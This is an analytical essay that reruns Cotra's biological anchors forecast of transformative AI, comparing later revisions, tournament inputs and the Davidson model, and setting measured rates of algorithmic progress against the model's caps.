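The bound is also weaker than it looks for 2060 because it relies on the best-guess trends. Those trends make the long-horizon median affordable in 2063, which fits the idea that developers will have abundant computation by about 2060. In the conservative test, the median becomes affordable in 2091, and the probability of TAI by 2060 is 23%, compared with 59% for the best guess and 84% for the aggressive test. Karnofsky's range of 25% to 75% covers most of that spread. But someone who doubts both the smaller anchors and the trends in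 hardware and algorithms would have no reason to be surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060.

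## Reruns of the model with other values

Reruns and updates of Cotra's model have given medians from about 2030 to about 2090, and the latest median came from forecasters who expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. The other inputs each person changed therefore matter as much as the halving time.

To separate the effects, the calculations below apply each change to the rebuilt curve, which uses six simplified distributions to reproduce Cotra's published forecast. The resulting dates will differ slightly from those her spreadsheet would give.

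### Hobbhahn's rerun

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) tried to change as few of Cotra's inputs as possible. He ran the model with his best guesses and with more aggressive values. He also gave an "independent impression", which allows for things the model leaves out, such as wars, pandemics and financial crises.

| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, independent impression |
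|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the requirement (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Price of computation halves every (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| FLOP per subjective second | 1e16 | 3e14 | 1e14 | 6e14 |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Weight on short-horizon anchor | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
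| Weight on medium-horizon anchor | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Weight on long-horizon anchor | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Median year | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |

He expected faster algorithmic progress for several reasons. Language models seemed to be improving faster than the image classifiers that Cotra relied on. Her estimate also left out the software that gets more work from each chip, such as compilers and programming libraries, which a billion-dollar industry was improving. AI systems had also begun to help with research, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

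He assumes a smaller model for a reason unrelated to algorithms. He suspects that the human brain is larger than a network with plentiful data would need to be, because the brain had to learn from little data. His best guess for the computation per subjective second is about 30 times lower than Cotra's.

The columns for his best guess and his independent impression have the same halving times but medians five years apart, so the halving time alone can't explain his results. The next table separates the changes in his best guess. It assumes that the number of parameters shrinks along with the computation per second, as in Cotra's treatment of model size, and that the lifetime and evolution anchors stay the same.

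| Change from Cotra's best guess | Median on the rebuilt curve |
|---|---|
| None | 2051 |
| Hobbhahn's halving times only | 2051 |
| His hardware prices only | 2054 |
| His anchor weights only | 2047 |
| His model size only | 2040 |
| All except the halving times | 2038 |
| All four | 2037 |
| All four, with no caps | 2035 |

The faster halving time does not shift the forecast on its own, and shifts it by about a year and a half in combination. Most of the shift comes from the smaller model, which lowers the neural network requirements by 2.7 orders of magnitude (OOM). Hobbhahn's 2036 is therefore mainly the effect of a change in the anchors, rather than of a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years.

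It is unclear whether he also changed the caps. His table has no entry for them, and he left some "smaller changes" to a separate document. His published median of 2036 doesn't settle this, because the model would give 2037 with Cotra's caps and 2035 with no caps. These dates are close because, with requirements this low, a project can afford the computation before the caps have held it back for long.

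In December 2023, Hobbhahn wrote that his median was now 2030 or earlier and that even his aggressive version had become too conservative for him. He also withdrew the one disagreement that had made his dates later, which was that hardware prices would fall more slowly. He had compared chips at a higher numerical precision than machine learning normally uses.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% probability of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 her own probability for 2036 had been about 15%. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, a change also reported by Stein-Perlman (2022) in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

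She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and most of them concern what TAI requires. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any job a remote worker can do, particularly in science. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough. If this automation made the field ten times faster, ten more years of work towards an AI scientist would take one year.

The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. She had thought long-horizon training was needed mainly to produce a model that learns new skills efficiently, and she now thought such models could come later, after less efficient ones had sped up research. She therefore gave explicit weight to scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain. That implies a horizon of one subjective second, 1.5 OOM below the short-horizon anchor's average of about 32 seconds.

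Only one of her reasons involves algorithmic progress, and that reason also covers hardware and spending. She had projected all three as simple trends, but she now expected them to speed up because profitable AI products would attract more research money and AI systems would automate some of the research. She gave no new halving time.

Two further reasons were that deep learning had not stalled and that progress on several benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations. The last reason was a correction to the 2020 price of computation. She had used an older chip, retail rental prices and a low estimate of how fully chips are used, which together understated FLOP per dollar almost tenfold.

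She left the rate of price decline unchanged, so the correction is a one-time shift of about one order of magnitude. On the rebuilt curve, it moves the median from 2051 to 2045. She listed this correction last and it required no new view of AI, but it moves the median more than any increase in the halving rate does under her caps.

Two developments pushed the other way, though she thought their effect was much weaker. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into products. DeepMind's new Chinchilla research on scaling had also found that networks train most efficiently on far more data for their size than earlier language models had used.

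The Chinchilla result, an algorithmic improvement, made Cotra's forecast later. It lets developers reach a given level of performance with less computation, but Cotra starts with a network of a fixed size, based on the brain, and asks how much data it needs. Chinchilla calls for more data at a given size. A commenter objected that nobody has to use the new recipe, so finding a better one could only bring TAI closer. That is right if the target is a level of performance, but Cotra's answer assumes that TAI takes a brain-sized network trained with the best recipe.

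Other commenters questioned the shape of her new forecast, which rises by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and by only 1 point a year over the following decade. She replied that the steep part reflects a boom in spending, which can't continue once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. One commenter answered that nobody can be sure when the boom will end, and that this uncertainty should smooth the curve.

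### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions they answered resemble inputs to Cotra's model, though they were not trying to rerun it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* enters the median superforecaster answer to each question, based on 31 or 32 responses, into her spreadsheet.

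| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8e18 in 2025 (as revised in 2022) | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

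The comparison kept Cotra's distribution of 2020 requirements, which the tournament had not asked about. With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gives a 3% probability by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. The median is about 2090, almost 40 years later than Cotra's. Inputs from the aggressive ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges move the median to about 2065, and inputs from the conservative ends move it past 2100.

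Spending made the largest difference, followed by hardware prices. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress had no visible effect. To test it, the institute multiplied their halving time by 1.7, its estimate of how much Cotra had lengthened the figures she started from, and ran the model with the resulting 2.7 years.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the rebuilt curve has a median of 2088, close to the published result. Replacing their halving time with Cotra's values doesn't change that date, because both rates reach every cap well before then. Without the caps, the superforecasters' inputs give a median of 2056. Algorithmic progress was the only input on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra, and the caps removed about 30 years of the difference it would have made.

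The 1.6-year figure is weak evidence because the question covered only image classification between 2024 and 2030. The hardware question was about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters also underestimated spending. By mid-2023 a training run had already cost more than they expected for 2024, although they made their forecast two years after Cotra's. Many of them started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while she worked backwards from what a company might eventually pay.

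The 2090 result also differs from what the superforecasters believed. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. Their demanding definition of TAI required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. They also seem to have rejected the premise that enough computation leads to TAI.

### Davidson's model and Crox's check

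Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy keeps Cotra's distribution of requirements but makes progress depend on research spending. In the report's model, AI systems also speed up research as they become able to do more of it. Its median date for AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks is 2043. Davidson gives 2053 as the comparable date from Cotra's model.

He attributes the ten years to three differences. His model allows more spending on the largest training run, includes the speed-up from automation, and lets developers use huge amounts of computation to run AI systems after training. He also estimates that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, at least twice as fast as in Cotra's model, but he doesn't list that among the causes.

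*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method further back, to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. It then covers Cotra, Davidson's model, and GATE, a model from Epoch AI. The last two derive the training requirement as Cotra did.

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, Crox found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, the product of a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute and a 3.0-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow only about 1.3-fold a year. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

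Alexander also gives 3.6 times a year as the forecast growth in effective compute, so he uses the same number for two different quantities. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, physical compute contributed about 2.8. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply less, about 2.6 times a year in total for the medium-horizon anchor. Davidson's summary, before any automation, gives about 5 times a year at first and 2.5 later. The forecast figure is therefore a rough average, but all of these values are far below 10.7. Growth of 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 adds 4.7 OOM over a decade.

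Cotra did not underestimate physical compute for the period that Crox examined. She expected the largest run to grow from roughly 1e23 FLOP in 2020 to 4e26 in 2025. That is about 5 times a year, or a little over 3 times a year if companies already had unpublished runs as large as she suspected. She forecast slower growth only after 2025.

A 2025 rerun of Davidson's model shows how much of the shift to forecasts of about 2030 comes from growth rates. The interactive version of the model originally gave 2040 for full automation of the economy. Raising the growth of effective compute from 2.5x to 12x a year, with cautious assumptions about how long this could last, moved that date to late 2034. The rerun also lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, on the argument that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. This change alone moved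 the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

The lower requirement is the less well supported of the two changes, because nobody had a good way to measure the 2.5%, and the rerun treated anything from 1% to 10% as plausible. But it accounts for at least as much of the shift as the faster growth, so the growth rates alone don't produce a date near 2030 in that version of the model.

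### Alexander's verdict, tested against the caps

Alexander concluded in his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's forecast failed mainly because of its estimate of algorithmic progress. He wrote that she and Davidson had both set this parameter far too low, though they were close on spending and the price of computation. Correcting it alone, he wrote, "would have gotten it very close" to the dates forecasters gave in 2026.

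He argues about the rate of progress and does not mention the caps. The table shows the results of running Cotra's model with the observed rates and different caps. In every row except the top one, algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient each year from 2020. In the rows where physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that growth starts in 2025 and lasts until spending reaches 1% of GDP, around 2031.

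| Algorithmic progress | Caps | Physical compute | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's halving times | Cotra's | Cotra's | 2051 |
| 3.0 times a year | Cotra's | Cotra's | 2051 |
| 3.0 times a year | Cotra's | 3.6 times a year | 2051 |
| 3.0 times a year | 1 OOM higher | Cotra's | 2044 |
| 3.0 times a year | 2 OOM higher | Cotra's | 2040 |
| 3.0 times a year | 3 OOM higher | Cotra's | 2036 |
| 3.0 times a year | None | Cotra's | 2034 |
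| 3.0 times a year | None | 3.6 times a year | 2032 |

With Cotra's caps in place, correcting the halving time does not change the median. Correcting the growth of physical compute as well makes no difference, because spending reaches its ceiling a decade sooner and further growth then depends on cheaper hardware. The verdict holds only if "algorithmic progress" includes the caps. Without them, the same correction brings the median to 2034, close to what Alexander claimed.

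The evidence for the faster rate also suggests that some of the caps are too low. Five years at 3.0 times a year is 2.4 OOM, already more than the 2 OOM that Cotra allowed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors for the whole century. At that rate, progress would reach the medium-horizon anchor's 3 OOM cap during 2026. Someone who accepts the new rate but keeps the old caps has to believe that progress is about to stop, or that the measured gains don't apply to training a transformative model.

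There is a case for the second belief. Cotra lengthened her halving times because she doubted that gains on existing tasks would carry over in full, and the rate of 3.0 times a year comes from existing AI systems. A reader who shares that doubt has reason to use a slower rate as well as a cap, which would put the forecast closer to Cotra's original than to Alexander's correction.

The caps also affect Alexander's claim that the choice of horizon hardly matters. He thinks that useful AI researchers may need horizons of a few weeks to a few months, which would make the short and medium anchors too low and the long one too high. He considers these errors minor compared with the effect of algorithmic progress. A horizon of one month instead of 8.8 hours raises the requirement by 1.9 OOM. If progress continues uncapped at 3.0 times a year and budgets keep doubling, that delays the forecast by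 two or three years. Once the caps and the spending ceiling have both been reached, the delay is about 14 years.

He also suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, using ranges instead of fixed values, might have shown that algorithmic progress was the crucial input. That would have worked only if the analysis had also varied the caps, because a faster halving time alone hardly changes the median.

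Alexander calls 2030 a good answer because it agrees with what forecasters expected in early 2026. He acknowledges that nobody had yet built AI of this kind, so the anchors remain untested. If such AI arrives in 2045, a forecast with the observed growth rates and Cotra's requirements will have been too early, and the error will have to come from the anchors or from obstacles other than computation.

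### Replies to the verdict

One commenter on Alexander's post doubted that a single number had produced the late date. The commenter suggested that Cotra's surroundings may have influenced which answers seemed reasonable to her, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked acceptable. They also pointed out that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, though Cotra attributed it more to reflection and conversation than to events.

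Alexander answered that he believed this less after looking into it. The ImageNet study was the only measurement of its kind when Cotra wrote, so she had little choice of rate. Even if she had adjusted it in the other direction, her date would still have been much too late. The rebuilt curve supports him on this point, since the unadjusted ImageNet rate gives 2041 even without caps.

The commenter replied, also correctly, that the 2022 revision lists several changes that shorten the forecast, and none of them simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra therefore had other ways to reach an earlier date. The price correction moves the median by six years, and Hobbhahn's smaller model moves it by eleven. These shifts show that the forecast could change, but they are not evidence that social pressure changed it. The commenter conceded that a suspicion of social pressure is hard to disprove.

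Another critic rejected the method as well as its inputs. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is wrong by a factor of about two, because some errors cancel. With five such guesses, the result is typically off by about a factor of five. But if one guess is wrong by many orders of magnitude, the product will be badly wrong even if the other guesses are good. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the reasoning behind them is no longer relevant to the question. The critic took the evolution anchor, whose calculation is dominated by nematode worms, as a sign that this had happened.

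The reruns partly support this. Cotra's errors did not cancel out, and her median depends most on the two largest guesses in her model, the requirement and the caps. But dropping the evolution anchor barely changes the median, so the nematodes are a poor example of the problem.

The same critic thinks Alexander misidentified the cause of the recent speed-up. By the critic's estimate, GPT-5 used less than 10 times the training computation of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the one before. Much of the improvement came instead from models that use more computation while answering. Cotra's model counts only training computation, so if the critic is right, assuming faster algorithmic progress would give an earlier date but attribute the speed-up to the wrong cause.

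A defender of Cotra replied that this source of progress would soon run out, because the extra computation quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people to do the same work. The gain would be about two years of progress, obtained almost for free. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, two years of growth is 2.1 OOM, less than half of what the disputed growth rates add up to in a decade.

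## What has been measured since 2020

Since Cotra finished her draft, researchers have measured algorithmic progress in language models in several ways. Their central estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 2 times to nearly 60 times a year, which means that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 2 to 11 months. These halving times are all shorter than Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years, and shorter than the 16-month ImageNet figure used in the aggressive test. The later measurements therefore support a halving time even shorter than the aggressive end of her range. They are weaker evidence about the caps, which affect the median date more, because nobody has measured the compute needed to train a transformative model.

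### Easy and hard targets

Each study fixes a level of performance and measures how much less compute newer methods need to reach it, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated that the ImageNet estimate could vary by about a factor of ten, depending on how difficult the target is. Older models can reach an easy target with some extra compute, so newer methods seem to save little, while nearly all of the improvement counts as algorithmic when the target is difficult.

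Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to computer vision results. Epoch AI gives their estimate of algorithmic progress as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 0.78. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 9 months, with a range of 5 to 15. Cotra's main source covered the same kind of task and gave a rate just over half as fast.

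Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the standard estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, a long-established collection of English text. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of training data becomes more useful by a constant factor every year. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates of improvement add up to the rate for compute.

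"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is usually rounded to a factor of 3 a year, about the rate in Crox's recalculation. Combining the ten best of around 90 versions of the statistical model gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

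Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the paper's trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, but its data include no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold. The paper also warns that some recent methods may help small models little or not at all. Its result is therefore not evidence that a tiny model with modern methods could match a much larger old one.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia is a narrow measure, and most harder tests last only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They related that number, C, to training compute, F:

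C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so it is hard to estimate k, the capability gained per unit of the natural log of compute, by comparing them. Ho and Denain's team instead used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the models that were the most capable when released, b, the part of capability that comes from algorithms, rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell about 6-fold a year.

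The range is a factor of 1 to 50 per year, mainly because k is estimated from only 12 models. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a factor of 4 per year, and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The team distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The most capable model doesn't always have the best algorithms, since a developer can make up for weak ones with more compute. Following the models with the highest b at each date gave a gain of about 9 times a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. Both calculations assume that k is constant.

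### Catching up with an earlier model

The fastest estimates measure how quickly developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, covers models released from 2023 to 2025. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of index scores, it picks out the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and draws a line through them.

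The median line falls 16-fold a year, a halving time of about 3 months. An average weighted by the author's judgement of each line's quality falls 57-fold a year, a halving time of about 2 months. The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and each is based on two to eight models. After also considering other studies, the author settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

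Matching an existing model's capabilities is easier than reaching them first. A smaller model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT language model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Developers who are catching up also know that the capabilities are achievable.

A single inefficient model can also distort a trend line if it is the first to reach a score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the example of Grok 3, the first model in its data to reach one of the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, though algorithms had not improved by an order of magnitude in that week.

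A commenter suspected that the result came from Grok 3 and Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model, both trained with huge amounts of compute. After removing them, the author still got a median of 16-fold, though the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The author then predicted a 20-fold gain for the next year, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold. Their remaining disagreement was over how much of that gain to call algorithmic progress, since newer models may also train more specifically for the benchmarks.

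### Pretraining and everything after it

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now train models further, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from 10 times more pretraining compute. Ho and Denain's benchmark scores and the MIRI analysis both capture part of such gains, but neither can measure them properly because companies publish little about the compute they use after pretraining.

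The MIRI figures also use each model's highest reasoning setting and exclude the compute used for answering. Some of the apparent reduction in training compute therefore comes from shifting compute to answering.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three well-known estimates of improvement, all between 3-fold and 4-fold per year. One is the 2024 pretraining estimate, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third measures the falling price of using models, so it can't confirm the other two even though the numbers are similar.

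Epoch AI's review, whose author also worked on the 2024 estimate, puts progress across all training at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He says this is a rough judgment that might change from day to day.

### Where the gains come from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments, whereas the estimates above come from models that developers chose to build. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction error. All the changes together reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, much less than the 21.7-fold they expected from multiplying the separate savings. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other improvements the experiments didn't cover gave a small-scale total below 100-fold, compared with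 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

They attribute most of the difference to two changes that save more compute as models get larger. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other is the Chinchilla rule for balancing training data and model size.

In experiments, Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to typical 2023 training runs of about 1e22 FLOP, the saving is 352-fold. Chinchilla multiplies this by 3.7 and all other improvements by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Efficiency therefore grew 2.1 times a year, which means the compute needed halved every 11 months.

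Gundlach and Fogelson's team gave no confidence interval for this rate. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers by 25% either way. But the models had at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers four or five orders of magnitude.

They did not test data quality, which may be a larger source of progress than they allowed for. In September 2026, Patel and Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which compares the gains from better model designs with the gains from better training text. The designs ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to the more recent OLMo-2, and the datasets ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to far larger and more carefully filtered collections. Most of the gain came from the data, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models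 mattered much less.

Better data counts as algorithmic progress for Cotra's purposes if it reduces the number of examples a transformative model needs. That reduction is uncertain, because filtering web pages may not help a model that has to learn from long tasks.

The table converts each rate into a halving time, for comparison with Cotra's 24 to 42 months.

| Estimate | What is held fixed | Gain per year | Interval | Halving time |
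|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, text prediction | Quality of next-word prediction | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 9× | 3–40× | 3.8 months |
| MIRI, median | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 16× | None given | 3 months |
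| MIRI, weighted average | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 57× | None given | 2 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | General capability | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 3.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction error, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | None given | 11 months |

The first interval may be too narrow, since Epoch AI's review gives 1.5 to 64 times a year after a data update. Cotra would also have discounted these rates. Her adjustment to the ImageNet figure would turn 8.4 months into 13 to 22 months, still shorter than her best guess. Only the 11-month estimate, which becomes 17 to 29 months, overlaps with her range.

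### Selection bias

The 2024 estimate assumes that everyone who trained a model in a given year had equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could make the estimate far too high or far too low, because developers differ in skill and decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests.

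If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the statistical model attributes part of the algorithms' effect to data and understates algorithmic progress. The reverse could also happen, since a company with much better algorithms might win with a modest amount of data while its rivals spend heavily to keep up. The model would then underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement over time to algorithmic progress.

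Whitfill simulated how a correlation between developer skill and dataset size would affect the estimated rate of progress, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstated progress. The study estimates the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by β, which measures how much extra data helps. It puts β at about 0.04, but experiments that keep the algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37. If the higher value is right, the study's rate is about nine times too high. The study attributes the gap to the scale of its models, and Whitfill offers his correction only as a first pass, since the two sets of results could differ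 for many other reasons.

If the full correction were right, the halving time would be 6.3 years instead of 8.4 months. That is longer than any of Cotra's values and longer than the 5.25-year maximum in the conservative test. No other estimate comes close to supporting the conservative end of the range.

Two other results suggest that the full correction is too large. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of a 3x gain a year, with a 95% interval from 2x to 40x. The review also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. With a 6.3-year halving time, five years of progress would be worth less than a doubling of compute.

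### When the caps would run out

The next table applies the measured rates to Cotra's caps, counting from 2020 and assuming steady progress. Its first row uses her own halving times.

| Rate | 2 OOM (lifetime, short-horizon) | 3 OOM (genome, medium-horizon) | 4 OOM (long-horizon) | 5 OOM (evolution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 2043, 2040 | 2050, 2040 | 2047 | 2053 |
| 2.1× a year | 2026 | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 |
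| 3× a year | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 6× a year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| 16× a year | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, even the evolution anchor reaches its cap on algorithmic progress in about 2030. If the medium-horizon anchor's halving time were 13 to 22 months, as Cotra's discount would suggest, it would reach its cap between 2030 and 2038, still sooner than the 2040 in her model.

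### Whether this refutes the caps

The most direct evidence against the smaller caps is in the MIRI data. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model in that data to score 20 on the index. According to the fitted line, the compute needed to match that score fell by about 2.2 OOM over the 28 months to July 2025. That is more than Cotra allowed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors for the whole century.

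But this measures how quickly models catch up. The first transformative model can't learn from the outputs of an earlier transformative model, so it benefits only partly from distillation, through weaker models that prepare its data. The estimates for the most capable models are a better guide, and they show slower progress.

Cotra's compute requirement assumes the methods of 2020, when Transformers were already standard. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. A trend that begins in 2012 therefore includes the large gain from moving to Transformers, which Cotra's requirement already assumes.

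Removing the switch to Transformers from their 3,360-fold total leaves about 9.5-fold. Excluding the 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla, which raised the requirement in Cotra's framework, leaves 2.6-fold. Multiplying by the upper estimates they quote for better data (3-fold) and for better ways of splitting text into units (1.7-fold) gives 13-fold, or 1.1 OOM. By this calculation, pretraining progress up to 2023 fits within all of Cotra's caps, even with some pre-2020 progress included. The calculation omits gains since 2023 and gains from later stages of training.

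The measurements also cover the wrong kind of task for some anchors. Next-word prediction resembles the tasks that the short-horizon anchor assumes, but none of the studies measures how quickly models are getting better at learning from tasks that take hours or months, the kind of task that the medium- and long-horizon anchors assume. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown called it an open question whether their trend would extend to tasks such as reasoning. For this reason, Epoch AI's interactive model includes a "domain transfer multiplier" that lets users set a different rate of progress for transformative models.

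The fastest rates are also hard to reconcile with the anchors. Without caps, progress of 6 times a year from 2020 would lower the short-horizon median to about 2e26 FLOP by 2026, less than the 4e26 that Cotra projected for the largest run of 2025. At 57 times a year, even the medium-horizon median would be under 1e24 FLOP, an amount that AI companies passed years ago without producing TAI. Either the anchors are too low or most of the measured gain doesn't carry over to a transformative model. At 3 times a year the conflict disappears, because the short-horizon median in 2026 would still be about 1e28 FLOP.

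The measurements are therefore the strongest evidence against the 2 OOM cap on the short-horizon anchor, since language models are close to what that anchor describes. They make the 3 OOM cap on the medium-horizon anchor doubtful but don't refute it. Someone could still defend that cap by arguing that better text prediction helps little with long tasks, but not by claiming that progress has stopped. According to Epoch AI's review, AI capabilities recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute.

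### If training compute stops growing

Even if recent algorithmic progress has been measured accurately, the same rate might not hold for decades. If some algorithms save more compute at larger scales, part of the measured gain came from rising budgets, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gain would have been much smaller if budgets had not risen.

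Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 63% yearly efficiency gain relative to LSTMs by assuming that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. In Cotra's model, physical compute grows only 36% a year once spending reaches its ceiling. If savings depended on scale in the same way, this slower growth would reduce the gain to about 11% a year, a halving time of 6.5 years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which capability depends on training compute T and algorithmic quality A:

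C = min(A, T) × T

When A is greater than T, better algorithms don't help until compute catches up. The same appendix also suggests why the slowdown might be milder. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If budgets levelled off, they could look for methods that work better at a fixed size. Better data might also keep helping without more compute, though nobody has measured how much.

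The effect of such a slowdown depends on when it happens. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, spending reaches the ceiling around 2031, and by then threefold annual algorithmic progress would have lowered the requirement by about 5 OOM. A sharp slowdown at that point would act like a cap of roughly 5 OOM on algorithmic progress for every anchor, whereas Cotra allowed that much only for the evolution anchor.
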